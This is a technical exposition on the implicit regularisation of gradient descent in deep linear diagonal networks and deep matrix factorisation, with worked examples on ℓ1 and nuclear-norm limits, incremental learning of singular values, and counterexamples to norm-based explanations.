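The example x = (2, 1) with target 2 shows the size of the effect. Its sparse solution is (1, 0), and the gradient on β₁ is always twice the gradient on β₂. Let ε = α^L be the starting size of the two terms that cancel in each coefficient. Solving the equations above gives the value of β₂ left over at the end of training:

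| ε | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.00067 | 0.00035 | 0.00018 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000035 | 0.0000018 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the third layer. Extra depth also slows training, because the loss is flatter near the origin in a deeper network. From ε = 10⁻⁶, β₁ reaches ½ after about 0.9 units of gradient-flow time with two layers, 8 with three and 31 with four. But a three-layer network can start from a larger value, ε ≈ 0.00015, and end with β₂ = 0.001. β₁ then reaches ½ after about 1.5 units.

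### Small starting weights and weight decay choose differently

With small starting weights, the exponent stays at 1 (the ℓ1 limit) as depth grows, while with weight decay it is 2/L and falls. Readers often confuse the two results, which agree only at L = 2. Woodworth and colleagues call the fixed limit surprising because of this difference, and because the exponent 2/L can return when a diagonal network is trained as a classifier.

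Suppose a three-layer diagonal network is trained on a single example, x = (1, 1) with target 1. Every β with β₁ + β₂ = 1 fits it. The weight decay penalty 3 Σ|β_i|^(2/3) is 3 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 3.78 at (½, ½), so with very weak weight decay the global minimum is at one of the sparse solutions. Without weight decay, if all weights start equal, both coefficients always receive the same gradient, so they stay equal and training ends at (½, ½), however small the starting weights are.

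The ℓ1 norm is 1 at all three points, so something else must break the tie. A formula in Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, shows what it is. For a network without the v part, and L ≥ 3, gradient flow minimises

α^(−(L−2)) Σβ_i − (L/2) Σβ_i^(2/L)

among the non-negative interpolating solutions. The exponent 2/L does appear here, but with a minus sign. Among solutions with equal ℓ1 norm, small starting weights therefore favour the spread-out ones, which weight decay penalises most.

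Small starting weights and weak weight decay can lead to different solutions even without a tie in ℓ1 norm. Suppose the training inputs are (5, 0, 2) and (0, 5, 2), both with target 10. The interpolating solutions lie on the line through (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 5). These points have ℓ1 norms of 4 and 5, so a three-layer network with small, equal starting weights ends near (2, 2, 0). Their weight decay penalties are 9.5 and 8.8, so weak weight decay favours (0, 0, 5), which has fewer nonzero coefficients.

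The two differ because weight decay depends on the final weights, while the bias of gradient flow depends on the gradient accumulated along the way. Three equal weights that multiply to 5 have squares that sum to only 8.8. With three or more layers and a small start, nearly all of the accumulated gradient goes into moving a coefficient away from zero, and it takes hardly any more to reach 5 than to reach 2. So all coefficients that end up positive have accumulated nearly the same amount, and those still near zero have accumulated less. This is the optimality condition for the smallest ℓ1 norm.

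### How fast the error shrinks

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, derived matching upper and lower bounds on the distance between the trained β and the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, assuming that this solution is unique. As ε shrinks, the distance is proportional to

- ε^(1−ρ) for two layers,
- ε for three or more layers.

The number ρ depends on the data and lies between 0 and 1. It is defined using the directions in which the ℓ1 solution can move without changing any training prediction. For each direction, the decrease in the total absolute value of the solution's nonzero coefficients is divided by the increase in that of the others, and ρ is the largest such ratio. If ρ is close to 1, some other solution has nearly as small an ℓ1 norm.

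For x = (2, 1), the only such direction lowers β₁ by 1 for every 2 it adds to β₂. So ρ = ½, and the two-layer error shrinks like √ε, as in the table. In the three-coefficient example, ρ is 0.8. Starting from ε = 10⁻⁶, the two-layer network ends with β₃ at about 0.11 and the three-layer network with β₃ at about 0.00011. To reduce β₃ to 0.001, the two-layer network would have to start near ε = 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the three-layer network could start near 10⁻⁵.

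Woodworth and colleagues showed earlier that, with two layers, it is sufficient for α to be exponentially small in the desired accuracy, and that α must be that small for Φ to match the ℓ1 norm in every direction at once. For one fixed dataset, the rates above give an error that is a power of ε, but the exponent can be so close to zero that reaching a small error is just as hard in practice.

For three or more layers ρ affects only the constant in front of ε, which is at least

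(1 − ρ)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + ρ)^(−L/(L−2)).

At ρ = 0.99, this is about 1,000,000 for three layers, 10,000 for four and 370 for nine. So using more than three layers still helps when the data make the ℓ1 solution hard to distinguish from other solutions.

Matt and Stöger tested the effect of noise in the targets using 60 random examples with 300 input features, five of which affected the target. The noise was up to 40 per cent of the signal's size. Without noise, the ℓ1 solution recovered the five true coefficients. With noise, it needed many more nonzero coefficients to fit the targets exactly, and ρ moved close to 1, although one sentence in their paper states that noise makes ρ smaller. The two-layer network's error then fell very slowly as ε shrank. At 10 per cent noise, networks of three, six and nine layers did progressively better, and the error of the deeper ones began to decay linearly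 at larger ε.

Matt and Stöger also measured the distance to the true coefficients, at a noise level of 3 per cent. Networks with at least three layers matched the accuracy of the ℓ1 solution from moderate starting scales, while the two-layer network had not matched it even at ε = 10⁻⁷. This is good evidence that depth helps in practice as well as in the limit. However, the experiments do not include any errors from training the layers, because Matt and Stöger computed the end points by running mirror descent on β with the exact potential.

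### Stopping early

Noisy targets are also a reason not to fit the data exactly. The standard tool is the lasso, which minimises ½‖Xβ − y‖² + (1/μ) Σ|β_i|. Its solutions for all values of μ form the lasso path, which starts at β = 0 and approaches an interpolating solution as μ grows.

Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that a single training run of a two-layer diagonal network can trace the whole lasso path. The average of β over the run so far follows the path, rather than β itself. Training time t plays the role of μ once it is rescaled to s = 2t/log(1/ε), where ε is the size of the starting predictor.

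With one coefficient and the loss ½(β − 1)², the lasso solution is 0 up to μ = 1 and 1 − 1/μ after that. In the network, β grows exponentially from ε, so in rescaled time s it stays near 0 until s = 1 and then jumps to 1. For s ≥ 1, its average up to time s is (s − 1)/s, which is the lasso solution at μ = s.

The theorem is exact in the limit ε → 0 if μ times each lasso coefficient only rises or only falls along the path. Berthier found that this condition held in 76 per cent of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four coefficients. When it fails, the averaged β is only approximately optimal, and the bound on its error depends on how far the path departs from monotonicity. In the plotted cases, the relative gap in the lasso objective stayed below 4 per cent. The result also covers weight decay, which at two layers penalises the ℓ1 norm as well. A run with weight decay λ, stopped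 at s, corresponds to a lasso penalty of strength λ + 1/s.

### Unequal starting weights

The clean ℓ1 limit for deep networks assumes that all coefficients start with equal weights. At two layers this doesn't matter in the limit of small weights, as Woodworth and colleagues showed. With three or more layers it does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, shrink all starting weights toward zero while keeping their proportions. The solution then minimises a modified ℓ1 norm,

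Σ (t_i⁺ β_i⁺ + t_i⁻ β_i⁻),

where β_i⁺ and β_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of β_i. The factors t_i⁺ and t_i⁻ measure how long a coefficient takes to grow from its starting weights under a gradient of fixed size.

In the parametrisation u^L − v^L, the growth time t_i⁺ is proportional to u_i(0)^(−(L−2)). Suppose a three-layer network trains on x = (2, 1) with target 2, and u₂ starts three times as large as u₁. A unit of β₂ then adds a third as much to the implicit penalty as a unit of β₁. The penalty is 1 for the solution (1, 0) and 2/3 for (0, 2), so training ends near (0, 2). The first coefficient has twice the gradient, but the second's larger starting weight outweighs this. With two layers, the growth time is logarithmic in the starting weight, so a threefold difference becomes negligible as the starting weights shrink, and the result is still (1, 0).

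The modified norm still favours sparse solutions, but it can change which inputs the network uses. Zhao and colleagues give an example with four inputs. Minimising the ordinary ℓ1 norm selects the third and fourth inputs, but halving the penalty on the first selects the first and fourth instead.

They also describe the path to the solution. All coefficients stay close to zero for a long time, until the one with the shortest growth time becomes visible. The visible coefficients then quickly adjust to fit the data as well as they can without changing sign, before another long wait. The proof covers only gradient flow in the limit of infinitely small initial weights. To show the steps clearly, they started a network at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and used high-precision arithmetic, which is far from ordinary training.

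### Finite steps and random batches

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis from gradient flow to gradient descent at any depth. They prove that if the steps are small enough, the weights converge to an interpolating solution that minimises the same potential as before, with the starting point shifted. Their bound on the shift is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier proofs for deep diagonal networks followed the path of gradient flow step by step and needed exponentially small steps.

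In the formulas for the network without v, each step's correction has the same sign and makes the starting value of every coefficient smaller. Finite steps therefore act like a smaller initialisation, which by itself brings the solution closer to a sparse one. But the shift is larger for coefficients that have had large gradients, so the starting values also become unequal, and the result is close to a weighted ℓ1 norm instead of the plain one. The bound on the shift grows as the starting weights shrink, so at a fixed step size the theorem does not guarantee the plain ℓ1 solution in the limit.

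The same holds for stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a randomly drawn batch of examples. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that the loss converges to zero with probability one, again with steps that need not shrink over time. Their proof covers only the network without v, so it requires a non-negative interpolating solution. For two-layer networks, Matt and Stöger cite earlier work in which adding random noise to the labels, or combining large steps with random batches, also acted like a smaller initialisation.

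### When the layers are not diagonal

All these results depend on each coefficient having its own weights. The equation for β_i then contains the other coefficients only through the gradient g_i, so one can integrate it separately. In a fully connected network with one output, every hidden weight can affect every coefficient, and the preference for sparsity disappears.

For products of full matrices, the natural guess is that singular values replace coefficients and the nuclear norm replaces the ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer products in a special case. Each training example gives the sum of the entries of W weighted by a known matrix, and these matrices must all commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. If they are also symmetric, a single rotation makes them all diagonal, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network. Training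 finds the solution that minimizes the hyperbolic entropy of the singular values, which amounts to minimizing the nuclear norm in the limit of small initial weights.

In matrix completion, the measurement matrices need not commute. Let A be the matrix for observing the entry in row 1, column 1, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, and let B be the corresponding matrix for row 1, column 2. Then AB = B but BA = 0. No rotation makes both diagonal, so the singular directions of W turn during training and the singular values no longer evolve separately. In the completion experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, two-layer products with small starting weights still came close to the smallest nuclear norm. Berthier, citing later work, notes that the nuclear norm cannot describe the bias of matrix factorisation in general.

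Unlike a diagonal network with one unit per term, a wide product can start with an end-to-end map close to zero and still train as if its weights were large. If two d × k factors have independent random entries of size α, the entries of their product are of order α²√k, but the squared length of each row of the factors is of order α²k, and the larger quantity governs training. In that case, training finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, without a bias toward low rank.

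## How depth makes singular values grow one after another

Matrix completion is the recovery of a matrix from some of its entries. The standard example is a table of film ratings in which each user has rated only a few films. Most methods assume that the matrix has low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 975 free parameters, and one of rank 10 has 1,900, so a few thousand of the 10,000 entries can be enough to determine the rest.

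The loss is half the sum of squared errors on the known entries. Its gradient with respect to a missing entry is zero, so gradient descent on a single matrix leaves that entry at its starting value. In the 2 × 2 example with three entries equal to 1, a single matrix that starts at zero ends with 0 as its fourth entry and has rank two.

Deep matrix factorisation replaces the single matrix with a product W = W_L ⋯ W_1 and trains the factors. Each weight then affects several entries of W, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing one. With two or more layers and small starting weights, the missing entry ends up close to 1 and W nearly rank one. This preference for low rank has to come from training, because the hidden layers are usually as wide as the matrix, so they don't restrict its rank, and the loss contains no penalty on the weights.

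### The speed of one singular value

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how fast each singular value of W moves under gradient flow when the layers are balanced. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. For a given layer l, let A be the product of the layers above it and B the product of those below, so that W = A W_l B. The chain rule gives dW_l/dt = −AᵀGBᵀ, and the motion of this one layer changes W at the rate

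−AAᵀ G BᵀB.

W is the sum of the terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, where u_i and v_i are the singular vectors for σ_i. In a balanced network, every layer has the singular values σ_i^(1/L). The matrix AAᵀ contains L − l layers twice, so it multiplies u_i by σ_i^(2(L−l)/L), and BᵀB multiplies v_i by σ_i^(2(l−1)/L). The exponents sum to 2 − 2/L for every l, so each of the L layers contributes −σ_i^(2−2/L) u_iᵀGv_i to u_iᵀ(dW/dt)v_i.

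The quantity u_iᵀ(dW/dt)v_i is also the speed of σ_i. The singular vectors may turn as well, but a vector of fixed length can only turn at right angles to itself, so the turning adds nothing to this component. Hence

dσ_i/dt = L σ_i^(2−2/L) s_i, with s_i = −u_iᵀ G v_i.

The pull on σ_i, written s_i, is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ_i grew. For a given W, depth affects how fast σ_i changes only through the factor Lσ_i^(2−2/L), which makes large singular values move faster than small ones under the same pull. The growth rate of a coefficient in a diagonal network contains the same power.

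### Two singular values under a constant pull

Suppose that the pull s stays constant. Integrating the equation gives the time a singular value takes to grow from ε to 1:

- ln(1/ε)/(2s) for L = 2,
- (ε^(−(1−2/L)) − 1)/((L−2)s) for L ≥ 3.

Now let two singular values start at ε = 10⁻⁴, with pulls of 1 and 0.5. The table shows when the first reaches 1 and how large the second is at that moment.

| L | Time | Second singular value |
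|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 49.5 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 198 | 0.0002 |

With a single matrix, the second singular value is half the first, just as its pull is half as strong. With two layers, the second value is a hundredth of the first, and with four layers it has grown to only four times its starting size. Three layers already give most of the separation that depth can add, because the second value cannot fall below ε.

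Growth also becomes more abrupt with depth. With two layers, the final rise from 0.1 to 1 takes a quarter of the first singular value's growth time, but with four layers it takes only about 2 per cent. For deeper networks, a plot of the singular values against time therefore shows long flat stretches and sudden rises.

In training, the pull shrinks as the fit improves. Arora and colleagues treat a case in which the comparison still holds. The data consist of one number, the sum of the entries of W weighted by a known matrix A. The gradient is then always a multiple of A, so once the singular vectors have settled, the pulls keep the same ratio as they shrink. Suppose one singular value has half the pull of the other and both start at 10⁻⁴. In a two-layer network, the smaller value grows like the square root of the larger. It is 0.01 when the larger is 1, and 0.1 when the larger is 100. With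 four layers it never exceeds 0.0004, however large the other becomes. Training stops when the weighted sum is right, so the gap between the two values remains.

### Recovering a matrix from few entries

Arora and colleagues tested whether depth helps recover a low-rank matrix. They generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed a random subset of the entries, and trained products of two, three and four matrices, all with hidden layers of width 100. They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001 and used a learning rate of 0.001. Training stopped once the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. They measured success by the Frobenius norm of the error divided by that of the true matrix.

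Depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix much more accurately than depth 2 when few entries were known, and all three depths did well when many were known. Depths 3 and 4 gave almost the same results, as expected from the table above. The pattern was similar when the data were random weighted sums of all the entries instead of single entries.

The deeper networks also started with much smaller products, because every layer had the same initial standard deviation. At width 100, the Frobenius norm of the starting product is about 10⁻³ for two layers, 10⁻⁵ for three and 10⁻⁷ for four. A smaller start favours low rank by itself, and Arora and colleagues found that halving or quartering the standard deviation improved the two-layer results but made no visible difference at depth 3. Even after quartering, the two-layer product started about six times as large as the three-layer product at the original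 standard deviation. Arora and colleagues allow that depth 2 might eventually catch up, but only from starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

A later experiment removes this doubt by showing that depth has an effect of its own. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) completed a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from 30 per cent of its entries. They compared networks of different depths by the norm of the product of their layers at the start of training. Two-layer networks needed a much smaller norm than deeper ones to keep the unwanted singular values equally low.

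Width affects the result less when the network is deep. In *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained products of layers to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 30 per cent of its entries. Training took fewer steps with wider layers. The shallow product overfitted, but the deeper one did not.

Arora and colleagues also plotted the ten largest singular values during training, for one, two and three layers. One task was a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 known entries. The other used 10,000 ratings, sampled at random to save time, from MovieLens 100K, which contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. In both tasks, with more layers, the singular values grew more slowly while small and faster once large, and the final matrix had a lower effective rank. The MovieLens plots are good evidence that the growth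 law applies outside synthetic data. The experiment measured only singular values and vectors, so it doesn't show whether the deeper network predicted the remaining ratings better.

### Exact solutions when the directions don't interact

The idea that linear networks learn a task in stages is older than deep matrix factorisation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the equations of training for a special class of starts. They assumed that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Fitting the data then amounts to fitting one fully known target matrix. They also assumed that the layers start with singular vectors that match those of the target and of each other. Each singular value σ then has its own target m and ignores the others:

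dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) (m − σ).

This is the general equation with a pull of m − σ. For two layers and a start at ε, the solution is

σ(t) = m e^(2mt) / (e^(2mt) − 1 + m/ε),

an S-shaped curve that reaches half its height after a time of about ln(m/ε)/(2m). Strong directions therefore come first. The equation for deeper networks can also be integrated, though the formula is more complicated.

Saxe and colleagues compared the two-layer formula with networks that started from small random weights instead of matched ones. Their training set had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 target features generated from a tree of categories. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well, both for a linear network and one with a nonlinear hidden layer. The networks learned somewhat later than it predicted, because directions that start out mixed compete until they separate.

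### How small the start has to be

S-shaped curves can overlap, so different speeds alone do not give separate stages. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the stages separate completely for two layers in the limit of infinitely small starting weights. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, asked how small nonzero starting weights must be for the stages to separate, and how this depends on L.

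They call the learning of two singular values incremental if at some moment the larger has nearly reached its target while the smaller has hardly left zero. In the examples here, the larger must have reached at least 90 per cent of its target while the smaller is at no more than 10 per cent of its own. If the targets are 2 and 1, their equation shows that the singular values can start as high as about 0.0007 with two layers and 0.024 with four. If the targets are 1.1 and 1, they can start at 0.0007 with four layers and 0.00009 with three, but must start below 4 × 10⁻²¹ with two.

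The theorem bounds this largest permissible starting value above and below in terms of r, the ratio of the two targets. As r approaches 1, both bounds shrink exponentially in 1/(r − 1) for two layers, but only as (r − 1)^(L/(L−2)) for L ≥ 3 layers. A two-layer network can therefore separate directions of very different strength, but separating similar ones requires a starting value too small for ordinary practice.

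The bounds cover gradient flow at every depth, and another theorem covers gradient descent with two layers. For gradient descent on deeper networks, Gissin and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They first prove the bounds for a model in which each coefficient is a power of one weight. They then show that deep matrix factorisation obeys the same equation if every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity, the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the data determine the target completely. More recently, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proved incremental learning for two factors without an aligned start. The starting weights can point in any directions as long as the starting matrix is invertible and small enough.

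### Greedy growth of the rank

In matrix completion the data do not determine the target, and the singular vectors have to turn during training. In the 2 × 2 example, the gradient at W = 0 is minus the matrix of known entries, with 0 in place of the missing one. The two pulls are 1.62 and 0.62, and the larger is along (0.85, 0.53). As the first singular value grows, its direction turns toward (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the all-ones matrix.

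Li and colleagues describe such training as a greedy algorithm. They study symmetric products W = UUᵀ and can reduce the general two-layer case to this form. Near zero the gradient is almost constant, so each component of U grows exponentially at its own rate, and the fastest one soon dominates. W is then close to a rank-one matrix, which training improves until it reaches a stationary point among rank-one matrices. If this point minimises the loss, training ends there. Otherwise, adding a small component to W in some direction lowers the loss. The component in the steepest such direction grows exponentially, and W approaches a stationary point of rank two.

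Greedy low-rank learning does the same thing explicitly. It adds one tiny column to U in the direction of steepest descent, trains all columns until they stop changing, and repeats. Older greedy methods adjust only the coefficients of earlier directions, while this one can also turn the directions themselves. In the 2 × 2 example, one column is enough because the all-ones matrix fits all three known entries.

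Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows this algorithm through the first stage, in the limit of infinitely small starting weights, provided that one direction is strictly steeper than the rest. If the rank-one matrix at the end of the stage minimises the loss, gradient flow ends there too, under mild further conditions. For later stages, their theorem assumes that the flow comes close to the next stationary point with a nonzero component along the steepest direction away from it. They expect this assumption to hold except in special cases but do not prove it.

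For three or more layers, Li and colleagues prove only the first stage, and only for layers that start as small multiples of the identity. Their result still explains what the third layer adds. If the start has size α and the second-steepest direction is ρ times as steep as the steepest, the leftover singular value after one stage is of order α^(1−ρ) with two layers but of order α with more. With α = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = ½, the first expression gives the 0.01 in the table above. With two layers, the leftover also grows with each stage, which raises it to another power below one. In deeper networks, each stage seems only to multiply it by a constant, which Li and colleagues support with experiments for the later stages. Going far beyond three layers reduces the leftover little further, because its order stays the same.

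The stationary points between stages are saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some direction. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that training from very small weights passes close to a series of saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. They proved this for the step from the saddle at the origin to the next one and supported the rest with experiments. The flat stretches in the loss curve occur while training is near a saddle.

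### When the gap closes

A gap between singular values during training does not guarantee a gap at the end. Suppose the fourth entry of the 2 × 2 matrix is known and equals 2, so the target has singular values of about 2.62 and 0.38. If the layers start as equal multiples of the identity and their product has singular values of 10⁻⁴, the larger singular value of a two-layer network reaches half its final value at time 1.9 and the smaller at time 10.8. With four layers, the times are 19 and 130. Between those times, the four-layer network is very close to rank one for a long time, but both networks end at the same rank-two matrix.

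Saxe and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the final outcome in general. When the data determine the whole map, a two-layer network ends at the best approximation its hidden width allows. If the width allows full rank, training fits every direction, including those it learned last. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with five layers, 11 inputs, hidden layers of width 6 and four outputs. The end-to-end map finished with four nonzero singular values whether the weights started small or larger. The small start affected the order of learning and the individual layers. Each layer ended with four large singular values, and any others stayed small.

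The learned matrix stays low-rank if a low-rank matrix fits the data, because training then reaches zero loss after a few stages and the gradient vanishes before the remaining singular values have grown. This happens in matrix completion when few entries are known and the target has low rank. Real ratings contain noise, and fitting noisy entries exactly usually takes a higher rank than the underlying pattern has. To get the low-rank matrix, a user must then stop training between two stages, which is easier in a deeper network because the plateaus between stages are longer.

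The stages must also be far enough apart. Gissin and colleagues trained products of 50 × 50 matrices on a rank-4 target with few measurements, and saw that all the singular values that had already grown changed again at the start of each new stage. With so little data, the best rank-two matrix isn't necessarily the best rank-one matrix plus a new component, so the network has to adjust what it has already learned. If the next singular value starts to grow before this adjustment is finished, training can miss the low-rank solution.

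The singular-value equation gives the speed of σ_i only when the singular vectors are known, so it does not describe how those vectors turn. Arora and colleagues derived a second equation for the vectors and proved that they can stop turning only if they align with the singular vectors of the gradient. In their two-layer experiments, the two sets of vectors were largely aligned whenever the singular values were changing. But the second equation does not guarantee that the vectors settle before the singular values grow. For two singular values of similar small size σ, the vectors turn at a rate of order σ^(1−2/L), the same order as the relative growth rate of σ. The worked example with constant pulls therefore illustrates the effect of depth but does not predict how a completion run will go.

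Yaras and colleagues study a fully known d × d target of rank r without assuming that the singular vectors have settled. Their layers start as orthogonal matrices, each multiplied by its own small scale, so they need not be balanced. Gradient descent then changes each layer only within a 2r × 2r block, in fixed directions that depend on the start and the target. Each layer's other d − 2r singular values stay equal to one another and never grow. For a 1000 × 1000 target of rank 5, gradient descent changes only a 10 × 10 block of each layer. The low rank is permanent here because the target is zero in the other directions.

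With three or more layers, weight decay can create the local minima described earlier, which keep only the strongest directions. This can make a gap between singular values permanent even when the target has nonzero components in the weaker directions.

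## Whether gradient descent minimises a norm, the rank or neither

Deep matrix factorisation tends to find low-rank completions when its weights start small. Training may do this by minimising the nuclear norm, which is often smallest at a low-rank matrix, or by minimising the rank itself. When many entries are known, minimising either one usually gives the same matrix, so experiments cannot show which one training minimises. When few entries are known, the two can give very different matrices, and on some problems training minimises neither.

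### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear-norm explanation comes from *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* by Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017). They wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ with a square U, so X can have any rank but no negative eigenvalues. Each observation is the sum of the entries of X weighted by a known symmetric matrix A_i. They considered the end point of gradient flow started at αX₀, where X₀ has full rank. They conjectured that if this end point approaches a limit as α shrinks to zero, and the limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices that fit the data and have no negative eigenvalues.

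They proved this for a start at αI when the measurement matrices commute. Let S(t) be the sum of the A_i, each multiplied by minus the error on its observation accumulated up to time t. Gradient flow then obeys

dX/dt = (dS/dt) X + X (dS/dt).

If the A_i commute, the solution is X(t) = α e^(2S(t)), and X and S always have the same eigenvectors. An eigenvalue μ of S corresponds to the eigenvalue x = α e^(2μ) of X, so

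2μ / log(1/α) = 1 + log x / log(1/α).

Let N be the matrix 2S/log(1/α) at the end of training. As α shrinks, the eigenvalue of N approaches 1 in every direction where X keeps a positive eigenvalue, and it cannot stay above 1 in the others. Now take any other matrix Y that fits the data and has no negative eigenvalues. N is a weighted sum of the A_i, and X and Y give the same result for each A_i, so trace(NY) = trace(NX). In the limit,

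trace(Y) ≥ trace(NY) = trace(NX) = trace(X).

For matrices without negative eigenvalues, the trace equals the nuclear norm, which completes the proof. The argument doesn't depend on how the errors change over time, so it also works if training uses only some of the measurements at each moment, but it requires infinitely small steps.

When matrices A and B do not commute, e^A e^B generally differs from e^(A+B), so the order in which the errors act on X matters. X can then drift in directions that no weighted sum of the A_i would produce. Gunasekar and colleagues calculated that substantial drift would require errors that oscillate extremely fast. They expected the errors in ordinary training to be smooth enough that the drift becomes negligible as the initialization shrinks.

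The experiments by Gunasekar and colleagues mostly agreed with their conjecture. They searched 3 × 3 problems with four known entries, covering 15 patterns of positions and ten possible values for each entry. From a small initialisation, most solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, and numerical error could explain the largest deviation. On the MovieLens ratings, the smallest nuclear norm that fits the training data was 8,391. Gradient descent on two factors reached 8,876, compared with 20,912 for gradient descent on a single matrix. The factored solution also had a lower test error than the minimum-norm one, 0.263 against 0.288, which suggests that the nuclear norm was not quite the right measure. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that gaps like this one might mean the conjecture needs weakening, though they could also come from numerical approximation or an initialisation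 that was not small enough.

### The same limit at every depth

Arora and colleagues' 2019 paper on deep matrix factorisation extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of layers, each starting at αI. Commuting measurements reduce the problem to a diagonal network whose coefficients are the eigenvalues of the product. When α is small, gradient descent leads this network to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm at every depth. If the eigenvalues are non-negative, this solution also has the smallest nuclear norm.

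It follows that a deeper network does not always minimise the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm, although it would with weight decay. Suppose both diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1. Each symmetric completion without negative eigenvalues has the same number c, between −1 and 1, in both empty places, and its singular values are 1 + c and 1 − c. The nuclear norm is 2 for all of them. For three layers, the quasi-norm depends on the sum (1 + c)^(2/3) + (1 − c)^(2/3), which is 2 at c = 0 and falls to 1.59 at c = 1 or −1. If every layer starts at αI, training keeps c at 0, where the quasi-norm is largest. Arora and colleagues use the same idea for larger matrices. In their problem, training ends at diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0), and adding a small number to two off-diagonal entries lowers every Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1.

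The proof therefore suggests that the nuclear norm describes training at every depth, but earlier experiments had shown that depth changes the result. To resolve this, further experiments on the same completion tasks compared the trained networks with the completion of smallest nuclear norm. When many entries were known, both methods recovered the true matrix. When fewer were known, the networks produced matrices with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-norm completion, and the difference was larger for three layers than for two.

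Smaller initial weights moved the two-layer solutions further toward low rank, so the finite size of the weights probably doesn't explain the disagreement with the conjecture. This makes the experiment good evidence against the conjecture, but it cannot settle the question, because the conjecture is about the limit of infinitely small initial weights.

Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a counterexample, a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix. Its key part is a 2 × 2 block with known entries 1, 100 and 100, with the 100s in opposite corners. Filling in the missing entry with 10,000 gives the block rank one, while filling it in with 1 gives the block its smallest nuclear norm. Gradient flow from an infinitely small start finds the rank-one completion of the whole matrix, which has nuclear norm 20,002, although the smallest possible value is 400. The earlier grid search could not have found this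 example because it covered only 3 × 3 matrices with entries between −1 and 1.

### A problem in which every norm grows

A counterexample to the nuclear norm leaves room for some other norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, closed off this possibility with a 2 × 2 completion problem. The two off-diagonal entries are known to be 1 and the lower right entry is known to be 0, so every solution has the form

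W = [[x, 1], [1, 0]].

At x = 0 both singular values are 1, the effective rank is 2, and every Schatten norm and quasi-norm is at its smallest. As |x| grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks. The effective rank is about 1.06 at x = 10 and 1.001 at x = 100. No solution has rank one, but the solutions come arbitrarily close to it as |x| grows. Lowering the effective rank therefore means increasing |x|, which raises all of these norms and quasi-norms.

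The sign of the determinant decides which of them wins. With balanced layers, a singular value that starts positive cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant of W never changes sign. If it starts positive, then throughout training

w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁.

As the network fits the data, the right side approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ has to grow without limit. When w₂₂ is 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are close to 1, w₁₁ must be above roughly 100. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm and quasi-norm of W grows at least in proportion to 1/√ℓ, up to an additive constant, where ℓ is the loss. Meanwhile, the effective rank approaches 1. Both results hold for every L ≥ 2.

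Under common random initialisations, such as independent Gaussian weights, the determinant starts positive with probability one half. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change its sign, so smaller starts do not avoid the problem. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends the example to matrices of any size.

The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this convergence only for two layers whose product starts at αI with α ≤ 1. In experiments, they trained networks of several depths from random starts, both balanced and unbalanced. The missing entry grew as the loss fell, and the effect was much stronger with three or more layers than with two. All the runs followed a common curve at first, but each eventually left it, and from then on the missing entry grew less for the same fall in loss.

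The example does not formally contradict the 2017 conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that the end points approach a limit, and here the missing entry diverges. Replacing the known 0 with a small positive number ε removes the divergence, but the result still conflicts with the conjecture. If the determinant starts positive and the network fits the data, the missing entry must end at 1/ε or more. For ε = 0.01, the nuclear norm is then at least 100, while the smallest possible value is 2.

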